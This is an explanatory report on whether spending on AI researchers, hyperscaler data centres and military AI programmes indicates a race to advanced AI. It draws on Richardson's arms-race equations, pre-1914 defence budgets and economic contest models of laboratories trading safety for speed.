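# Researcher pay, company investment and military budgets as indicators of the race to advanced AI

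## What spending can show about a race to advanced AI

Companies and governments spend very large sums on artificial intelligence, and commentators often describe them as racing one another to build it. On many accounts, the goal is advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, including AI research. The competitors' effort is difficult to observe, but their spending on pay, construction and defence is much easier to see. Analysts therefore use spending to estimate effort, and sometimes to predict when advanced AI will arrive, though both uses rest on assumptions that can fail.

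### The competitors and what they want

The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies and company divisions known as frontier laboratories. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their work depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run the models. Much of the compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and usually Oracle. The two groups overlap, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Meta trains its own models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Google and Amazon are each an Anthropic shareholder, supplier and reseller. States also compete, above all the United States and China.

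The goal of the race is less clear than the word "race" suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, writes in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) that it is uncertain what exactly the laboratories are racing toward, but that the goal often seems to involve automating a large part of human labour, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found a narrower goal in the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he paraphrases the company as saying that the core of its business plan is AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

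Hyperscalers also have a more immediate goal, which is to win customers who rent their machines. Legislators who vote for military spending may have a quite different race in mind from the one Anthropic is spending on. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies its recommendations by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and lists priorities ranging from munitions and shipbuilding to drones.

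### Why outsiders look at money

Spending is a useful indicator mainly because so much else about the race is secret. Epoch AI's essay notes that top researchers know valuable trade secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. Governments also classify their plans. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" but gives almost no information about its purpose, except that the details are available at a higher classification. The sum is still public because Congress has to vote on it. Companies that sell shares to the American public must also publish accounts, even if they withhold details of their research.

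Competitors have reasons to talk up a race, so their statements are weak evidence that one exists. Their spending is better evidence because it costs them money. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline covering 2017 to 2023, collects cases in which executives and former officials invoked Chinese competition to argue against regulating American technology companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg argued that privacy rights would make US firms fall behind. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust law would make China more competitive, and their ties to the industry emerged within days. These cases do not show that the competition is imaginary.

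Three kinds of spending recur in the debate, and they differ greatly in size. Epoch AI's rough figures for annual researcher pay run from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at frontier laboratories. Company investment is far larger. In *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, Murugaboopathy (2026) calculated for Reuters that the capital expenditure of five hyperscalers (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough to cover more than 18,000 salaries of $30 million. For the military, the Department of War has asked for $102.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI in 2027, less than a fifth of what the five companies spent in those nine months.

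### Indicators and validity

An indicator is something measurable that stands in for something the observer cannot measure directly. For example, a neighbour's heating bills can indicate how cold last winter was. They often work quite well, since people burn more gas in cold weather. But a bill also rises when the gas company raises its prices, when a new baby keeps the family at home all day, or when the supplier overestimates the meter reading. An indicator is valid to the degree that it moves with the thing it stands for and not with something else. Validity is separate from accuracy, since a bill can be correct to the penny and still be a poor guide to how cold the winter was.

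Published figures are often imperfect measures of AI spending, which is a separate problem from whether AI spending measures competition. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) examines the most widely quoted figure, the $794 billion in capital expenditure forecast for US hyperscalers that year. That figure leaves out private companies and firms outside the United States, and includes some projects unrelated to AI and some data centres in other countries. The bank's economists added the missing companies and subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They arrived at about $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States. By this estimate, the hyperscaler figure understates worldwide AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US investment by about the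 same amount. The method is also imperfect, since it counts everything above the 2022 level as AI, and Goldman Sachs concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify. Two cross-checks, one from company profits and one from official investment and trade data, gave similar totals.

That repairs the first link only. A perfectly measured trillion dollars could still reflect something other than competition.

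### Four explanations for a rise in spending

Rivalry is one of four explanations that fit a rise in total spending. If rivalry is the cause, a company will spend more after a competitor does, even when its own orders and borrowing costs have not changed. It will also pay for things partly to keep them from the competitor, such as a researcher hired away from another laboratory. According to Epoch AI's essay, when the winner takes a vast prize, even a small improvement in the odds may be worth a lot. The essay compares this with high-frequency traders, who pay huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Rivalry also implies that competitors would slow down together but not alone. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic prospectus, in which the company is willing to take most steps to pace the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does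 so.

If customer demand drives spending instead, each company's spending should follow its own sales and orders, and fall with them, whatever its rivals do. There is plenty of evidence of demand in late 2026. 王 (2026) reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, an article for a Chinese business outlet, that third-quarter cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google, and that Microsoft's backlog of contracted business reached $677 billion.

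A rise in prices would make spending grow faster than the number of chips and megawatts of capacity it bought, and would widen suppliers' profit margins. Margins have widened, and Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) described a shortage of memory chips for AI and a record margin of 72% at Samsung, one of the main makers. Rivalry or demand can raise prices when supply is short, but neither necessarily does so by itself.

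Finally, if cheap capital is driving the boom, spending should rise when interest rates fall and share prices climb, and fade when capital becomes more expensive. Companies with no stake in AI should also be spending heavily at the same time. In the autumn of 2026, borrowing costs and bond yields were rising and AI shares were selling off. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), Meta was nonetheless seeking up to $95 billion from new shares, and SpaceX had signed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. That is hard to reconcile with easy credit as the main cause. Cheap equity is harder to rule out, because even after the fall some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and a company valued that highly can raise a lot of money by selling a small stake.

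More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and demand is especially hard to separate from rivalry. Part of a hyperscaler's demand comes from laboratories that want compute to beat other laboratories. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) lists Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon among the companies with large Anthropic contracts. Such a contract is an ordinary sale for Microsoft, but Anthropic may be signing it to compete with other laboratories.

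Some evidence that commentators treat as a sign of rivalry fits several explanations equally well. Murugaboopathy found that the five companies' capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. Companies desperate not to fall behind might spend this much, but so might companies with full order books because, as an AI practitioner told 王, they must pay for a data centre years before customers have paid to use it.

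For states, the closest equivalent to customer demand is a war that uses up weapons. In October 2026, MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* reported that the House of Representatives had proposed $60 billion of extra defence money, largely to replace munitions and pay for active conflicts. A military budget can grow for that reason even if no one considers what China spends on AI.

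### Four questions to ask of any sum

How much a sum shows about a race to advanced AI depends on what it buys. More than half of the $102.5 billion in the Department of War's request is for drones, defences against drones and the logistics around them. Cheap attack drones may matter a great deal in a war without helping to create a machine that can carry out research. Pay is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a salary of $30 million may buy rare ability, a competitor's secrets or skill at managing a large team. Such salaries can also arise without a race, through the superstar effect, by which small differences in ability become large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market.

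Spending may also show who is responding to whom. Two budgets that rise together are weak evidence of a response, because both may have the same cause. All three big cloud companies, for example, saw their sales jump in the same quarter. Better evidence would be one party consistently changing its spending after the other does, or an event that changed one party's spending for reasons that didn't apply to the other. The strength of the response is measured by the reaction coefficient, the amount by which one party raises its spending for each unit its rival spends. This coefficient is central to Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races.

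Then there is price and quantity. Spending is the price of each unit multiplied by the number of units, so growth in spending combines growth in both:

(1 + growth in spending) = (1 + growth in price) × (1 + growth in quantity)

If a company's spending on chips doubles while chip prices rise by 25%, it has bought 60% more chips, because 2 divided by 1.25 is 1.6. A rise in spending on pay also has to be separated into higher pay per person and more people. Anthropic's staff cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about three and a half times as much as a year before, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). But its workforce also grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Nearly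 two-thirds of the cost was stock-based pay, whose reported value depends on the company's valuation, and the total covers all employees, not only researchers. The total therefore doesn't show how much the price of a researcher rose.

Finally, companies may not spend what they plan or promise. Delays can reduce spending even when a company still wants to spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records that Microsoft lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Commitments are an even weaker guide to actual spending. TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion that Anthropic has promised for chips and servers since late 2025, and nearly double that when cancellable and planned contracts are included. Mint puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through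 2030. Both outlets took their figures from the same prospectus, and neither figure represents money already spent.

The gap can be wider with governments. A budget request is what the government asks for, an appropriation is what the legislature grants, and an outlay is what the treasury pays. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before, but only $1 billion of it was in the base budget (Breaking Defense, 2026). The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass budget measures by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations. Senate appropriators later offered the group an additional $3 billion in the regular bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A chart of the arms race based on the request would have shown funding at more than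 200 times the previous year's level, even though Congress had not granted most of the money.

### High spending, rivalry and the arrival of advanced AI

People arguing about the AI race tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that spending is high, that rivalry drives it, and that advanced AI is near.

Whether spending counts as high depends on what it is compared with. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment at 1.8% of US output in 2026, while investment in earlier technologies of comparable breadth peaked at between 2% and 5%. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its bill as the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in US history after inflation, but says in the same paragraph that it is only 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average. Even a sum that everyone agrees is high may reflect customer demand, prices or cheap capital rather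 than a race. The earlier building booms in Goldman Sachs' comparison are a reason for caution, because an economy can invest heavily in a useful new technology without any contest for a decisive lead.

If rivalry does drive the spending, the spending shows what the competitors believe about the prize and about each other, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. They might spend heavily even if they think success is unlikely. To a company that cares only about expected value, one extra percentage point of probability of winning $10 trillion is worth $100 billion. They may also be competing for something that has little to do with advanced AI, such as a larger share of the cloud market.

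Progress can also come without any rise in spending. Morningstar, an investment research company cited by TechCentral.ie, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text with AI, at the same level of performance, fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026. When prices fall that fast, a flat budget buys far more than it did before. Spending does affect when advanced AI arrives, because it pays for the compute that laboratories use in training and experiments. But estimating a date from spending requires knowing how much compute the money buys and how much capability that compute yields, and neither can be inferred from how intense the rivalry is.

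## Military budgets before 1914 and Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather. He was also a Quaker, and while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War he began trying to express the causes of war in equations. He later tested them on the military budgets of four countries that had gone to war in 1914. Neither of his two books on the subject found a publisher in his lifetime (Körner, 2014, *Richardson on war*). His model has since become the usual starting point for studying arms races, in which rivals raise their military effort unusually fast, each in response to the other. It has had limited success with real budgets, for reasons that matter when trying to detect a race from spending.

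### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson compared the alliance of France and Russia with that of Germany and Austria-Hungary. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures for the four defence budgets, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
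| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

The total rose by 45% in four years, and each year's rise was larger than the last: £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. Richardson plotted each rise against the average level of spending in the two years it spanned. The four points lay almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of 0.73, so the yearly rise was about £730,000 larger for every extra £1 million the countries were already spending. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes him as "incredulous about the marvelously good fit". But four points are very few, and they overlap, because most of the yearly totals go into two of them. Germany also accounts for more than half of the final rise.

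The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £195 million, a figure Richardson thought was meaningful. *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, his note to *Nature* (Richardson, 1938), had redefined the quantity in his model as threats minus co-operation, counting trade as a form of co-operation. On this reading, the goodwill between the alliances would have been just enough to offset £195 million of military spending, and the race began because they spent £199 million in 1909. A difference of £4 million is weak support for that explanation.

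### The equations

Let x be the military spending of one country or alliance and y that of its rival. Richardson's equations give the speed at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the equation for x, the term ky is the country's reaction to its rival's spending, and Richardson called k a defence coefficient. If k is 0.2, every £100 million that the rival spends makes this country's own budget grow £20 million a year faster. The term −ax, which he called fatigue and expense, reflects that the more a country already spends, the harder it finds a further rise. The constant g, which he called grievance, covers whatever pushes spending up or down regardless of the rival's budget. It is positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one. In the rival's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

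These labels are only one way to interpret the coefficients. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that *a* could equally be the speed at which a country adjusts towards the budget it wants, or a measure of bureaucratic inertia. The equation would be the same in each case, so an estimate of *a* can't show which interpretation is correct. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas contest models of AI laboratories generally assume that competitors choose their strategies carefully.

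To get from the equations to his straight line, Richardson assumed that the alliances were alike, with k = l and a = b. Adding the equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

so the growth of the total depends on its level along a line of slope k − a. His data therefore put k − a at about 0.73 a year, but they do not give k itself. A reaction coefficient of 0.8 with a brake of 0.07 fits exactly as well as a coefficient of 1.73 with a brake of 1. The assumption of similarity was also rough, since France and Russia together spent 37% more than Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1909.

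### When spending settles and when it runs away

Spending stands still when both rates of change are zero. Solving the two equations for that case gives a single balance point, provided that ab and kl are not equal:

x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y₀ = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

To see whether spending returns to this point after a disturbance, let X = x − x₀ and Y = y − y₀ be the distances from it. The grievances cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Using the equation for X to eliminate Y gives

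d²X/dt² + (a + b) dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0

The solutions are combinations of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ is a root of

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

With positive coefficients, spending settles only if ab > kl. Both roots are real, add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab > kl, the roots have the same sign and a negative sum, so both are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one root is positive, and almost any disturbance grows exponentially.

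The condition can also be explained less formally. Suppose a country permanently raises its budget by £1. Its rival eventually raises its own budget by l/b pounds in response, and the first country then adds k/a times that amount to its budget. The original £1 has therefore led to a further increase of kl/ab pounds, and successive increases shrink only if this is less than £1.

Take two identical countries with a = b = 0.3 and g = h = 5. If k = l = 0.2, then ab is 0.09 and kl is 0.04, so spending settles. It does so where 0.2x − 0.3x + 5 = 0, which is at 50 each. If k = l = 0.4, then kl is 0.16 and the brakes are too weak. Each country's spending follows dx/dt = 0.1x + 5 and grows without limit. Starting from zero, each country would spend:

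| Years | k = l = 0.2 | k = l = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 85.9 |
| 20 | 43.2 | 319.5 |
| 30 | 47.5 | 954.3 |

After two years the budgets are still close together, so someone with only a short run of figures could easily mistake a rise that will level off for one that won't.

Strong reactions to each other's spending can produce a race even between contented countries. If k = l = 0.4 and both grievance terms are −5, the balance point is again 50 each, but it is now a tipping point. Spending falls if both countries start below it and grows without limit if both start above it. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness of this kind.

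### Budgets that rise together without a race

Two countries that ignore each other could produce the same budget figures as the runaway race above. Suppose each raises its military budget every year by 5 plus a tenth of the current level, perhaps because tax revenue is growing and the army gets a share. Each budget then follows dx/dt = 0.1x + 5, the same equation as in the race, so no statistical test on the two budgets could show whether the countries were reacting to each other. This is an identification problem, meaning that the data can't identify the cause because different causes would produce the same data.

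Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975), in *Complete Solution to Richardson's Arms Race Equations*, found that the 1907 to 1914 budgets Richardson used as evidence agree with his model, but that a simpler model in which spending stimulates itself could also explain them. They complained that researchers usually tested only the sum of the two sides' spending and ignored the difference.

The difference is worth checking. If two similar alliances react to each other, subtracting one equation from the other gives

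d(x − y)/dt = −(k + a)(x − y) + g − h

so the gap between them should approach a fixed size, ever more slowly. If each side's spending simply feeds on itself at the same rate, the gap should keep changing in one direction, ever faster. In Richardson's table, the gap widened from £31.4 million in 1909 to £51.3 million in 1912, by more each year, and then narrowed to £44.4 million in 1913. Neither simple model fits that.

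Two countries' military budgets can rise together for reasons other than their rivalry. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, a RAND study of five great powers between 1870 and 1939, examined whether their military spending was a response to economic growth. Smith adds that both countries may be responding to a third, or that each may have an arms industry and a military establishment pushing up its own budget.

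Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers would need a case in which one side's budget changed for purely domestic reasons. They would also need data on revenue, prices and diplomatic crises, to account for anything affecting both sides, and a breakdown of what each budget bought and which countries it was meant to be used against. Because governments can react to plans, researchers would need the dates of decisions as well as payments. In 1913, for example, France and Russia agreed on railways that would speed up Russian deployment only by 1917–18, and German officials considered a programme of their own in reply.

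Historians have some of this evidence for the years before 1914. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, traces the start of the land arms race to Russia's recovery from defeat by Japan. Good harvests after 1909 raised Russian revenue, and the government put much of it into rearmament. These harvests are close to an ideal example of a domestic cause because they had nothing to do with Germany. A reorganisation of the army in 1910 then made mobilisation faster. Russian planners wanted an army that could fight in any direction, but Germany and Austria-Hungary noticed that it could mobilise faster.

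Later steps are harder to classify. A crisis over Morocco in 1911 led Germany to shift its priority from battleships to the army, and the Balkan war of 1912–13 alarmed several powers at once. Stevenson also finds direct reactions, most clearly when Germany's army law of 1913 prompted France to lengthen military service from two years to three. He considers action and reaction the best of the usual explanations for this race, although it explains little on its own because it doesn't account for how the spiral starts.

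His account also shows that the budget totals obscure what the money was for. The countries competed mainly to have more trained men and to mobilise faster, and equipment probably made up less than a quarter of Continental army budgets. Some of the spending was for other rivalries. Austria-Hungary was arming against Italy, its nominal ally, until 1911, and Germany was building battleships against Britain, whose spending Richardson's total leaves out.

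### What later tests found

Statisticians have since looked for reactions in much longer series. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) applied a form of causality analysis to twelve pairs of countries or alliances that scholars commonly described as racing. This method tests whether one side's past spending helps predict the other's spending, after accounting for the other's own past spending. For most pairs, the two series were independent. Where they found a connection, the data did not support the form of Richardson's equations.

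Smith's review also finds limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations linking military budgets over time. The best candidate was India and Pakistan, whose spending from 1962 to 1997 looked like a stable process of action and reaction. The pattern seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) reports that even the earlier pattern disappears in an alternative analysis based on the level of hostility between the two countries. The paper also describes the Cold War evidence as ambiguous and dependent on how researchers specify the model.

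Studies of many countries have produced stronger results, at least for neighbours. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, used global data for 1960 to 1999 and estimated that an initial rise in one country's military spending ends up more than doubled, both there and in its neighbour. But a regional crisis can raise spending in both countries, which can look like one reacting to the other. Dunne and colleagues, using a database of 136 countries for 1988 to 2003, found that a country's military burden rose with spending in the surrounding region, while the effect of its rivals' spending was small and statistically insignificant. Imitation of neighbours, or circumstances they share, would explain this better than fear of enemies.

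This doesn't prove that governments ignore their rivals, because a mistake in the chosen measure of spending, the exchange rate or the time lag can hide a real reaction. Smith also warns that researchers with so many choices to make can keep adjusting the specification until it confirms what they already believe. The French reaction of 1913 suggests that governments may react strongly on particular occasions rather than at a steady rate. Nobody appears to have made a serious attempt to apply Richardson's equations to AI spending. Montgomery's *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) comes nearest and cites Richardson as an inspiration, but it uses different equations, invented parameters and code that produced an impossible count of −16 simulations without a winner.

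### How fast is an arms race?

Political scientists who study whether arms races lead to war need a list of arms races, and most have identified them by fast growth in military spending, without estimating reaction coefficients. Horn's dissertation, *Arms races and the international system*, developed one such measure. It requires that a country's military spending grow faster before a dispute than its own average rate over the whole period of study, and that the growth be speeding up.

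*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) looked for arms races within periods of rivalry. Most earlier studies started from disputes, so they could miss any race that deterred one. Requiring a rivalry also excludes pairs of countries that have no quarrel but whose budgets happen to grow at the same time. Rivals' budgets can still grow together because of a common cause, such as economic growth in both countries.

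A common threshold for an arms race in this literature is growth in military spending of 8% a year on both sides for three years. In Richardson's table, French spending grew by 12%, 11% and 18% from 1911 to 1913, and German spending by 1%, 9% and 40%. France and Germany were in an arms race before the First World War if the threshold applies to average growth, which was about 14% and 15%, but not if both countries must reach 8% in every year.

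Critics can fairly call any such threshold arbitrary, since nothing in the idea of an arms race favours 8% over 6% or 10%. Nioutsikos argues from the case of Greece and Turkey that the basic spending needed to sustain a rivalry changes with its intensity, so researchers must establish that baseline before they call any growth abnormal. The choice of definition has also affected results. In 1979 Michael Wallace counted arms races before 28 of 99 disputes and found that 23 of the 28 ended in war. Paul Diehl's 1983 re-analysis used a different measure, merged many of the cases from the world wars, and found 13 arms races, three of which ended in war.

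Thresholds can be defended on the grounds that a conclusion may hold under a different threshold even if the count changes. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried both Diehl's and Horn's measures on several sets of disputes and found a link between arming and escalation to war with either measure. This is evidence about what tends to follow a joint build-up, but it doesn't show whether either side was reacting to the other.

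It is also unclear which AI spending to count. The thesis *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026) describes the competition between the United States and China as mainly a "latent" arms race, over enabling resources such as semiconductors, computing power and talent. Companies pay for much of this, so a threshold for military budgets could miss it. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure doubled in a year, which would pass an 8% test for that year, but it would also pass if each company were responding only to its own customers.

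## Models of a contest between AI laboratories

Richardson's equations describe an arms race with no finish line, in which each government responds to its rival's budget at a fixed rate. Economists who study research races model them as contests for a prize. Each competitor's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, and each spends until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. Its response to a rival's spending therefore depends on the size of the prize, the number of competitors and who is ahead. A company may even respond to a rival's extra spending by cutting its own.

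### More rivals, larger prizes

In an early model of this kind, Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered a number of identical companies that each make one investment, x, at the start. The money buys a rate of discovery h(x), and the first company to make the discovery takes the whole prize. If H is the sum of all the companies' rates, the chance that a given company has won by time t is

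[h(x) / H] × (1 − e^(−Ht))

The first factor is the company's share of the total effort, and the second is the chance that anyone has made the discovery by then. Let W be the value of the prize, r the interest rate and a the combined rate of the company's rivals. The company's expected profit is W·h(x)/(a + r + h(x)) − x, which is greatest when

h′(x)(a + r) / (a + r + h(x))² = 1/W

A larger prize makes the right-hand side smaller, so the company goes on spending until extra money buys much less progress.

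For illustration, suppose that $10 billion buys a discovery rate of 10% a year, that quadrupling the money doubles the rate, and that the interest rate is 5%. Solving the equation for identical companies gives:

| Companies | Prize | Spending per company | Total spending | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 billion | $12.1 billion | $24.1 billion | 4.6 years |
| 5 | $100 billion | $7.4 billion | $36.8 billion | 2.3 years |
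| 2 | $200 billion | $24.5 billion | $49.0 billion | 3.2 years |

In Loury's model, each company spends less when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning is smaller, but the discovery comes sooner. Someone who watched only one company's budget would wrongly conclude that competition had eased. Loury also found that the companies spend more than is best for them as a group, because they duplicate much of each other's work.

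### Leaders, followers and giving up

In Loury's model, no company can be ahead, because one that has worked for five years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday. Later economists divided the race into stages so that one competitor could lead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) showed that the leader then makes a greater effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race, where both companies increase their research if the follower catches up.

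The follower may also give up. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) reviews models in which progress is certain once a company pays for it. In these models, a company that falls even slightly behind drops out at once, because it can't hope for a lucky break and any further spending would be wasted. When progress depends partly on luck, the follower stays in but spends less and tends to fall further behind. Either way, the expensive part of the race is a short battle at the beginning, after which the winner can finish the work under little pressure.

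Doraszelski thought this a poor description of many real races. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and brought its target date forward by two years. In his own model, a company's chance of success depends on its accumulated knowledge as well as its current research. A leader with a lot of knowledge has a good chance of winning even if it eases off, so the follower eventually works harder. The follower may still work less in the early stages if knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates. Total spending isn't necessarily highest when the two are level. Heavy spending by a company that is behind, such as Meta's on hiring in 2025, is therefore hard to explain with Harris and Vickers's model but not with Doraszelski's.

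Laboratory experiments give the older theory only partial support. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the Harris and Vickers model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. But Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort was highest among players who were level. A close race therefore seems a fairly safe explanation for high effort, though it is much less settled how followers behave.

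### Cutting safety to win

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams gain speed by giving up safety. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Winning depends more on skill than on taking risks when μ is high.

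Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

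Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
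| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, and so does a team that knows it is weak. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, if μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

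This model does not include spending. A laboratory that skips a month of testing competes harder, but its spending may stay the same or even fall.

### Gan's model of three laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a contest with a prize and a danger that threatens all the competitors. Three frontier laboratories compete during what he calls the takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts 5% of its compute into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

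A higher research share brings an earlier arrival date, T. Arriving early matters because the laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each one's chance of winning is

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all laboratories)

The strength of the contest, κ, determines how much a lead raises a laboratory's chance of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises that chance from one third to 55%.

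Speed also adds to the danger of losing control of AI, because the laboratories reach each level of capability with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all three. Each laboratory therefore maximises

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where H is the cumulative hazard for the whole industry, r is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize and B is what a laboratory keeps even if it loses. The first term is the chance that no catastrophe happens.

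Whether a laboratory slows down depends on how much one more month would reduce the hazard. If all three laboratories had to follow a common rule on research shares, they would accept a month's delay whenever it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which equals the loss from waiting. A racing laboratory would accept the delay only for a cut of at least 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard and it disregards the harm to the other two. Another 7.5 points come from the chance of taking the prize from them.

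The racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule it takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. Gan then asked how much of that gap in risk the contest explains. He removed it by awarding the prize by lottery, and he removed the hazard externality by making each laboratory count all the danger its own research adds. The answer depends on which he removed first:

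| The contest's share of the gap | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Hazard externality removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. Citing only the 91% figure would exaggerate the contest's role, and at the lower level of risk the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average.

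Gan assumed that racing laboratories put 50% of their compute into research and chose the contest strength that produces this share, so these numbers do not measure how hard real laboratories are competing. The 18 months is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the 69 months is a result. The 50% share determines only the product of the contest strength and the prize's share of the industry's value, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed fits as well as a smaller prize that depends strongly on speed.

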